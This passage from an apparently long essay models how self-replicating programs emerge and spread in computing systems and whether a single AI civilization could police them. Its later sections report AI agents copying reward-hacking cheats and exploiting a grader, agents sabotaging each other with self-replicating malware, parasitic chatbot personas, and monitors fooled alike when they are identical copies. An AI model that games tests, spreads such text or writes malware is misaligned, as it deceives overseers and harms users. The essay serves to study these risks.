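- p is the replicator density, or the chance that one of these programs can copy itself.
- q is the establishment probability, or the chance that a new replicator spreads before something destroys it.

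This is the earlier formula λqN with the rate of appearance λ split into f and p. If each program is an independent trial, the chance of at least one takeover is about 1 − e^(−E), as in the earlier calculation for parasites. This chance is about 10 percent when E is 0.1, 63 percent when E is 1, and over 99 percent when E is 5.

Researchers have measured p in only a few media. It is between about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in Avida, depending on program length, and 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the 2026 dialect of BFF. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza also found replicators by random search among Lisp programs. These media may not be typical, since people tend to study replicators where they expect to find some.

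The only direct measurement of q is the 22 percent from the seeded runs of 2024. The ordinary 2024 runs provide a check because they give an estimate of p × q. In those soups f was 1, and 40 percent of runs had a takeover within 16,000 epochs, or about 2.1 billion program runs. A 40 percent chance corresponds to an E of 0.51, so p × q was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the density in the 2026 dialect by 22 percent gives a figure about 30 times higher, but that difference matters little at the scale of a civilization.

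No one has measured f, which depends on how people build and run their computers. There are published figures for N, but the largest are for machines no one has built.

### From operations to programs

Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, cites a rough estimate by Robert Bradbury that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom considers this figure cautious because it assumes only designs that people already understand. One of these, by Eric Drexler, is a computer that performs 10²¹ instructions per second and is the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply. It would take 10²¹ of these cubes to match the planet-mass computer, and they would fill a cube about 100 kilometers on a side.

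To convert operations to programs, suppose that every program runs for 8,192 steps, the limit in the BFF soups, and that simulating one step takes about 12 machine operations. Each program then costs about 100,000 operations. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

N = 10⁴² × 3.15 × 10⁷ ÷ 10⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁴ programs per year.

This is probably an underestimate for random code, since most random BFF tapes stop long before the limit.

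For comparison, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's AI computing capacity in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Together they could perform about 3 × 10²² operations per second, or run 9 × 10²⁴ programs per year. This overestimates the rate, because AI chips reach such speeds on large blocks of arithmetic and would run small, unpredictable programs much more slowly. Epoch AI also estimates that this capacity tripled in 2025. If it somehow kept tripling every year, it would match the planet-sized computer in about 41 years.

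A random program has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of containing 100 particular bits. The planet-sized computer would still produce such a program about 240 trillion times a year if it ran random code, although Adami told Quanta Magazine (2015) that the probability of getting 100 bits of information by chance is effectively zero in a finite universe.

### Three cases

The table shows E for one year, assuming that every program can overwrite others (f = 1) and that q is 22 percent. The last column shows how small f would have to be for the expected number of takeovers on the planet-sized computer to be only one a year.

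| Case | p | E, present AI chips | E, planet-sized computer | f that gives one takeover a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code in Avida or BFF | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10³⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| BFF with tuned byte frequencies | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| One fixed 25-byte program | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | None, even at f = 1 |

In the first two cases a takeover is certain. The huge values of E are not literal counts, because the first replicators to spread would leave little room for others. In the third case, the chance of a takeover in a year is less than one in 10 quadrillion. The computer would have to run for roughly a million times the age of the universe for the expected number of takeovers to reach one.

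Another experiment, using the long-tape Forth soups of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives a similar answer to the first case. Replicators able to take over emerged after about 180 billion instructions. At 12 machine operations per instruction, the planet-sized computer could repeat that experiment about 10³⁷ times a year. This calculation doesn't require separate values for p and q, or a definition of what counts as one program.

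The planet-sized computer runs about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as many programs as the present chips, but the three answers are the same for both. This is because each additional bit that has to be right halves p, so doubling N makes up for only one more bit. With f = 1 and q = 22 percent, a year on the present chips is enough to expect a takeover by a replicator that needs about 81 particular bits. A year on the planet-sized computer raises this to about 146 bits, an increase of only about eight bytes.

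The size of the computer matters only for replicators between the two limits. Replicators in Avida and BFF need about 25 bits, which is below that range, and the fixed 25-byte program needs 200, which is above it. The smallest Tierra replicator is within the range, because its 22 instructions amount to 110 bits. If it were the only replicator of its length and q were again 22 percent, E would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the present chips and about 5 × 10¹⁰ on the planet-sized computer.

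The size of the computer would also matter if engineers could approach the limits of physics. Bostrom mentions Seth Lloyd's upper bound of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram of matter, which is far beyond any known design. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could run so many random programs in a year that the 25-byte program would be expected to appear about 10¹⁸ times, and E would be about 2 × 10¹⁷.

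If p is 10⁻⁸, lowering f by making shared memory rare does little to prevent takeovers. Even if only one program in a trillion trillion could overwrite others, the planet-sized computer would still average about 700 billion takeovers a year. But if f is exactly zero, because no program can write to another or because the system never runs what they write, no amount of computing produces a takeover.

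### How uncertain the third case is

The third case counts only the known replicator in a variant of SUBLEQ, so it is a lower bound. The same kind of bound was 14 orders of magnitude too low in Avida.

In Avida's 15-instruction replicators, only about 5.1 instructions' worth of the code has to be right. If the SUBLEQ replicator has the same proportion of slack, only about 8.5 bytes' worth of its 25 bytes has to be right. That would make p about 3 × 10⁻²¹ and E about 2 × 10²³, so the answer would change from almost impossible to certain.

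There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in a different language. A year on the planet-sized computer is long enough to expect a takeover if about 18 or fewer of the 25 bytes have to be exactly right, but not if more do.

The experiments do not determine p, the fraction of random programs that are replicators. If n random programs include no replicator, p is probably below 3/n, so a few billion executions without one suggest that p is below about 10⁻⁹. The known replicator implies that p is at least about 10⁻⁶⁰. Values across most of this range fit the evidence equally well, and testing a thousand times more programs without finding a replicator would lower the upper limit by only three orders of magnitude. Working out how many of the known replicator's bytes can change without breaking it would probably reveal more about p.

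### When the code is not random

The calculation also assumes that every program is a fresh random draw. In practice, people or machines write most programs for a purpose, and many computers run the same ones. A billion machines running identical software with identical inputs amount to one trial, so N should count different programs rather than executions. Even if the planet-sized computer ran each program a trillion times, it would still try 3 × 10³² different programs a year, which is ample if p is 10⁻⁸.

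The larger difficulty is that no one knows p for ordinary software. It could be much lower than for random code, since programmers usually have no reason to make their programs copy themselves. But ordinary software contains complete routines for copying files and starting other programs, which random code would have to produce by chance.

*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) describes an experiment with self-copying programs on an ordinary Windows XP computer. Sperl judged that almost all mutations to such programs would be lethal in x86, the machine code of most PCs, because x86 instructions vary in length, have no end markers, and have numerical values attached directly to them. Sperl therefore wrote the program in one-byte codes, which the program translated into x86 as it ran. The program copied itself to a new file under a random name, flipped some of the copy's bits, and started the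 copy.

After a few dozen generations, the computer began to fill with running copies of the same file. A mutation had broken the routine that chose names, so the program kept choosing the same name and starting the same file again. In a longer run, a mutation disabled the instruction that produced mutations, and exact copies of the mutated program took over. These runs were seeded, so they don't measure p, but they show that a small error in a program that already copies files and starts programs can produce uncontrolled copying, and that the replicators that take over may be unable to evolve.

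#### Errors in memory

Ordinary software can also change through hardware errors, but computers correct most of these. A common scheme stores each 64-bit word with eight check bits, which let it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. If each of the 72 bits has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping between checks, the chance of at least one flip in a word is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the chance of three, the fewest that could go unnoticed, is about 6 × 10⁻³².

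Even that would allow up to 60 billion unnoticed errors per second if the planet-sized computer read one word per operation. Designers can greatly reduce the number by adding more check bits. With words of about 80 bits and a code that caught any group of up to four flips, unnoticed errors would occur less than once in a thousand years. This assumes the flips are independent, which they would not be if one fault damaged many bits at once.

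Error correction protects against accidental changes, but it does not stop programs from rewriting one another. In the BFF soups, replicators took over in about half of the runs without mutation. A large system with perfect memory could therefore still produce replicators wherever it lets programs modify other programs.

#### Learned and evolving code

Replicators could be much more or much less common in code produced by a search or a learning process than in random code. In Avida, biasing the instruction frequencies made replicators about 250 times as common. Adami and LaBar raised the yield further by repeatedly taking new frequencies from the replicators they had just found, though the gains shrank each time. The wrong bias can also reduce the yield to zero. A program generator trained on human software might similarly produce copying routines very often or learn to avoid them.

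How common replicators become also depends on what the search rewards. In the arithmetic soups of *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, programs had to copy themselves to last. Almost every surviving program therefore becomes a replicator under such rules, and p for random code affects only how the process starts. If the system copies programs itself, they gain nothing from being able to copy themselves, though they may still acquire the ability by accident or because it helps with a task.

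### Spread against removal

A replicator can arise often without taking over. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, gives the example of two mirror-image molecules, each acting as a template that catalyzes the formation of its own kind from the same building blocks. A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, so each molecule also speeds up the breakdown of its own kind. If both are equally stable, the mixture settles at equal amounts of each. Fischbacher concludes that in such systems a replicator's abundance depends on its stability and removal rate as well as its rate of reproduction.

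Fischbacher acknowledges that this does not apply to systems whose designers chose the rates without regard to thermodynamics. In a BFF soup, a replicator overwrites its neighbor and no reverse process restores the old code. On a computer, usually only other programs or whoever runs the system can remove replicators.

Suppose that each replicator makes copies at rate b, and that something deletes each copy at rate d. Let x be the chance that the descendants of a single replicator eventually die out. The first event is a deletion with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise it is a copying, and then the descendants of both replicators have to die out, so

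x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = d/b. If b is greater than d, the second applies and q is 1 − d/b. If b is less than or equal to d, extinction is certain and q is zero. For example, if b is one copy per second, deleting copies at 0.5 per second gives a q of 50 percent, and deleting them at 0.9 per second gives 10 percent. At 1 per second or more, no replicator of this kind takes over, however large N is.

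#### Evidence from computer viruses

White, Kephart and Chess, researchers at IBM, found the same threshold in their models of computer viruses. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (1995) describes their simulations of 100 computers. The number of infected computers rose and then leveled off when the virus spread five times as fast as people removed it, but there were only small outbreaks when it spread 10 percent more slowly than people removed it.

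White and colleagues also monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years. Fewer than 10 percent of the thousands of known viruses for the DOS operating system turned up in an incident on these PCs, and even the most common viruses affected only a small percentage of them. These figures suggest that q can be low on real computers even for replicators that people designed to spread. But they don't measure q, because some viruses may never have left the collections of antivirus researchers.

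A change in the medium can also push a replicator below the threshold. The Brain virus spread when people started their computers from infected floppy disks. Once most PCs had hard disks, people rarely started them from floppies, and White and colleagues saw Brain only once in their sample after 1990. A temporary increase in removal has a shorter-lived effect. In March 1992, a scare about the Michelangelo virus led people around the world to check their computers, and they found many other viruses. Reports of incidents fell for a few months and then rose again.

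The threshold also depends on how computers are connected. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analyzed a model in which infected computers can infect their neighbors until they are cured and become immune. A small initial outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate per connection exceeds the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly the network amplifies spread. If every computer has 10 neighbors, the spectral radius is 10. If 10,000 computers each connect only to one central hub, it is 100, although the average computer has about two connections. Hubs therefore make removal much harder.

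#### How fast removal has to be

Replicators in a BFF soup can at most double their numbers in each epoch, so deleting more than half of the copies after every epoch would wipe out any replicator. But the deletion rate has to exceed half for each type of replicator separately. If a detector caught 99 percent of all replicators but missed one type entirely, that type would survive and spread without competition from the others.

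On an ordinary processor, replicators might have to be removed very quickly. The BFF palindrome copies itself in about 256 steps, or some 3,000 machine operations, which take about three microseconds on a processor that performs a billion operations per second. If the replicator could run continuously and always had room for another copy, it would double about 20 times in 60 microseconds, producing about a million copies, so a daily scan would come far too late. Limiting how often programs run, or how many new ones they can start, would slow the replicator enough for deletion to keep up.

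Removing replicators faster than the threshold rate keeps them rare but does not stop new ones from appearing. If new ones arise at r per second, their average number settles at r/(d − b). Suppose the planet-sized computer runs 10³⁷ programs per second, with p at 10⁻⁸ and f at 10⁻²⁰. About a billion new replicators then arise every second. If each replicator lasts one second on average and makes 0.9 copies in that time, their number will settle at about 10 billion, a tiny share of all the programs.

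Each new replicator in this example leaves nine descendants on average before its line dies out, and any of them could mutate into a faster copier. If one copy in a billion is a mutant that copies itself twice per second, about nine such mutants arise every second. Because they copy themselves faster than the deletion rate of one per second, half of them would establish themselves. To prevent takeovers, removal therefore has to outpace both the replicators that arise directly from random code and the fastest one that mutation can produce in the time available.

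## Whether a single AI civilization would face uninvited replicators

A singleton could itself set several of the quantities in that estimate. It could decide which programs may overwrite others and how quickly to delete anything unauthorized. Writers on AI have mostly asked whether natural selection will shape advanced AIs. That question concerns agents that already exist and multiply, so the answers only partly apply to replicators that arise from material unable to copy itself.

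### Why AIs might evolve

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because people want different AIs for different jobs, many AIs working in parallel finish sooner, and a varied group tends to make better predictions than a single system. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data, and AIs can imitate one another. Some kinds will spread more than others. The argument requires some resemblance between one generation and the next, but it doesn't require an AI to copy itself.

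Hendrycks expected the most successful AIs to be selfish, meaning they would increase their own numbers at the expense of others, whether or not they intended to. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will usually bring its owner more profit. Competitors then copy it or lose business. An AI generation could last minutes, so millions could pass in a human lifetime.

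The argument depends on competition, and Hendrycks conceded that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. A singleton would provide such coordination, although Hendrycks thought it more likely that many AIs would develop side by side. Rival companies and armies would then no longer decide which AIs spread. But there would still be reasons for variety, since a singleton would also benefit from specialists and parallel workers. Selection among them would depend on what the singleton rewarded and what it failed to control.

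### Why a singleton could stop them

Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A country that held back its most competitive types of agent would lose productivity, and less restrained countries would overtake it. A singleton has no rivals to overtake it, so it can tax some types, subsidize others and ban the most dangerous. It can also allow experiments, because it can step in later if one turns out badly.

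Bostrom was much less confident that unwanted types could be prevented from arising at all. He thought that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying errors negligible, but that new types would also come from learning, upgrades, and untried combinations of modules. Preventing all of that might require a society that bans experiments. A singleton might not even want to prevent new types. When Bostrom defined "singleton", he mentioned that a superintelligent one might run evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

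A singleton spread over many stars also cannot watch everything at once. Bostrom suggested giving every colonist it sends out a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law to check that any offspring share the desire. The checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

The expected number of defections depends on how fast the chance of one approaches zero. If the chance is 10 percent in the first century and halves every century after that, the expected number over all time is 0.2. If the chance is instead 10 percent divided by the number of the century (5 percent in the second, 3.3 percent in the third), it also approaches zero, but the expected number of defections reaches one after about 12,400 centuries and keeps rising. The checks would have to improve even faster if the number of colonists kept growing.

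### Exact copies

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. An AI's goals can be stored as digital information, so a system can keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that differ.

Redundant copies could protect an AI civilization's goals from random errors for an extremely long time. Suppose that a system keeps 31 copies of every bit and restores the majority value once a year, and that each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping in between. The majority changes only if at least 16 copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the goals take up a quadrillion bits, the expected number of wrong bits after a trillion years is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.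 As with memory errors, this assumes that the copies fail independently.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made the related argument that machines that copy themselves accurately do not evolve. He was replying to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky asked how much selection there would be, and answered with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation is

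Δz = cov(w, z),

where Δz is the change in the average value of some trait from one generation to the next, z is an individual's value for the trait, and w is how many offspring the individual leaves compared with the average. If all the individuals are identical, the covariance is zero and the average never changes. If they are nearly identical, it changes very slowly.

Encrypted instructions, the safeguard that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, would keep tiny machines nearly identical. Yudkowsky noted one exception, an assembly fault that causes the same fault in a machine's offspring. He compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. In his example, a normal machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a faulty one takes 999.99999 seconds. The ratio of faulty to normal machines doubles about every 3,200 years, or 100 million generations. Without deaths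 to free up material, the machines would run out of it long before the ratio doubled, since a population that starts with one machine and doubles 266 times reaches 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe.

In an essay, Yudkowsky explained why evolution would not produce complex adaptations in such machines. A commenter objected that a single step of selection could cause a disaster. If the machines multiply until a separate circuit switches copying off, one mutation that breaks the circuit produces a machine whose descendants never stop copying themselves. Sperl's self-copying Windows program failed in much this way.

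Another commenter was more worried about the machines' software than about the machines. That seems right, because a new program can overwrite an old one thousands of times per second without using up any material. A computer can therefore easily supply the turnover that Yudkowsky's machines would lack.

### What exact copying leaves out

These arguments make it plausible that a singleton could keep its own agents from drifting, but they do not show that its computers would be free of replicators.

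Suppose that the singleton makes M copies of its authorized programs and that each has a probability u of turning into an uninvited replicator through a copying error. In its other computing, new replicators arise at a rate of λ per unit of computing. With N units of that computing, the expected number of uninvited replicators is

Mu + λN.

Error correction and encryption can make Mu as small as anyone likes, but they don't reduce λN, as the BFF soups without mutation showed.

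Accurate hardware may even help an uninvited replicator by preventing the kind of copying errors that wiped out the longer replicator in Coreworld. Memory that corrects flipped bits does so for everything it stores, including an unwanted replicator's code. Yudkowsky also lists accurate inheritance over many generations among the requirements for complex evolution.

Comparing copies with an approved original would not find a replicator of this kind, because it has no approved original. The singleton would have to police much more than its own copying:

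- every place where the system runs code that another program wrote, including interpreters, simulations and evolutionary searches;
- backup, update and file-sharing services, which would copy a parasite as accurately as anything else;
- agents that learn, since their code can match the original while their memories no longer do;
- messages and records that agents treat as instructions;
- the monitors themselves.

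A rule that only approved programs may run would cover some uninvited replicators, but not those that are code inside interpreters. It would also forbid the experiments that Bostrom wanted a singleton to allow, if applied strictly.

Policing on this scale is hard, but a singleton would be unusually well placed to do it. It could change the instruction set on every machine or limit how many programs each one starts, and no competitor would force it to save money by skipping checks. It also wouldn't need to catch every replicator, as long as it deleted each kind faster than that kind could copy itself.

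The first replicators would probably be primitive. Those in the soups were at most a few dozen bytes long and could not plan, so the likely damage is wasted processor time and overwritten data. To threaten the singleton's control, their descendants would have to evolve a great deal unnoticed. Tierra's long stasis suggests that such evolution would not happen automatically, although Tierra was a far smaller and simpler medium.

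### Cheating and chatbot personas

Records and messages belong on the list of things to police for replicators because an AI agent built on a language model acts on the text it reads. One agent's text can therefore change what another agent does, much as one program's code can affect another program on a shared processor.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads this way. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Teams shared a record of each member's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. In the network experiment, agents saw only the code of six neighbors, not whether the system had accepted it.

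| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents (working alone) | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A team record with cheats that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Neighbors' code, with no neighbor cheating | 2% |
| Neighbors' code, with at least one neighbor cheating | 44% |

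The reviewer detected cheats well, approving only one of 172, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Detecting a replicator is therefore of little use unless something also removes it.

Vaid placed one cheater in each network of 256 agents. In the next round, 11 percent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did, so the share grew by about 40 percent per round. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12 percent.

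The cheating stopped, however, when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. This effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

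A cheat that leads other agents to write similar cheats is a replicator only in a loose sense. It contains no instructions for copying, and in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated wrote its own version. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and no copying had occurred. Those cheats arose spontaneously but separately, as many agents reacted to the same faulty test and to an instruction that passing code would be accepted.

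People and AI agents have also made replicators on purpose. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that researchers have studied prompts that make AIs pass them on since at least 2024. Anderson also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which agents with conflicting goals shared a codebase, and some sabotaged others with self-replicating malware. No human asked for the malware, but agents wrote it deliberately. A singleton whose agents can program would also have to guard against deliberately written replicators, and how often they appear does not depend on the density of replicators in random code.

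The best candidate for an unplanned replicator is a type of text that chatbots and their users pass on. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, documented chatbot personas, often with mystical ideas about spirals and AI consciousness, whose users posted material online on their behalf. Some of these posts work as seeds, so that when another user pastes one into a chatbot, the chatbot may take on the same persona and encourage that user to post as well. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and estimated a total of between 2,000 and tens of thousands. The estimate is rough because Lopez found the cases by searching rather than by taking a representative sample.

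Lopez called a persona parasitic only if it harmed its user. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argued that the replicator is the pattern of text and that the persona is a symptom of it. If so, a persona can be sincerely friendly while the text behind it harms its users as it spreads. Douglas also expected the harm to depend on how the text spreads. Text that relies on a long relationship with one user spreads less well if that user breaks down, whereas text that spreads through the training data of future models depends on the user only until it is posted online. The spread of text that passes directly between AIs doesn't depend on people's wellbeing at all.

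Skeptics who commented on Lopez's article attributed the spread to people. One compared the chatbot to a curved mirror that enlarges its users' half-formed ideas. Another suggested that users were trying to help beings they believed to be conscious, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The users' motives matter for deciding whom to blame, but they don't settle whether the text replicates, since a virus also depends entirely on its host's cells to copy it.

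The stronger reason for doubt is that a spontaneous replicator has to arise from material that cannot copy itself. Chatbots readily continue whatever style of text they receive, and people have long shared messages that ask to be shared, so copying was already part of the medium, as in Barricelli's number worlds. Still, nobody seems to have designed these texts to spread, and Douglas pointed out that such patterns could appear spontaneously, as prions do. The case would be much stronger if someone traced a line of seeds through several generations and found that inherited changes made later ones spread better.

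### Open-ended code, sharing and monitors

Hendrycks, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, and Finnveden and colleagues disagree more about what a civilization's computers will be doing than about evolution. If a singleton does nearly all its work with fixed programs, replicators have little material to arise from. Anthropic expects something closer to the opposite, at least in the near future. It considers it plausible that agents will interact with one another more than people interact with people or with agents, before anyone understands how to make this go well. Such agents constantly write and run new code. By the earlier estimate, if replicators were as common as in BFF, even a tiny fraction of a civilization's computing would be enough to produce them. A singleton would therefore gain more from choosing media in which copying is hard than from cutting back on open-ended code.

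They also differ on how much programs will share. The argument that parasites are inevitable depends on shared copying machinery, which a singleton could restrict. But sharing spreads warnings as well as exploits. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents with a shared library worked on 71 mathematical problems. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. About 14 percent of the agents cheated, while 24 percent refused and took steps such as alerting others. Without the library, the exploit would have spread less easily, but fewer agents would have known that anything was wrong.

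Monitors may be the hardest part. Anderson considers it unclear whether bad behavior that spreads among agents can also spread to the AIs that watch them, and recommends using monitors from different model families. A message with a 1 percent chance of fooling each of ten monitors has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of fooling all ten if the monitors are independent, but still a 1 percent chance if they are exact copies that respond in the same way.

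This is a problem for any plan that relies on exact copies to keep a civilization stable. Bostrom suggested that a digital mind could appoint a copy of itself to oversee its upgrades and reverse any that changed its values. The copy would share the original's blind spots as well as its goals. A singleton could avoid this by giving its monitors different designs, but it would then have to make sure they all had the same goals. Error correction cannot do that, because it only keeps each design unchanged.
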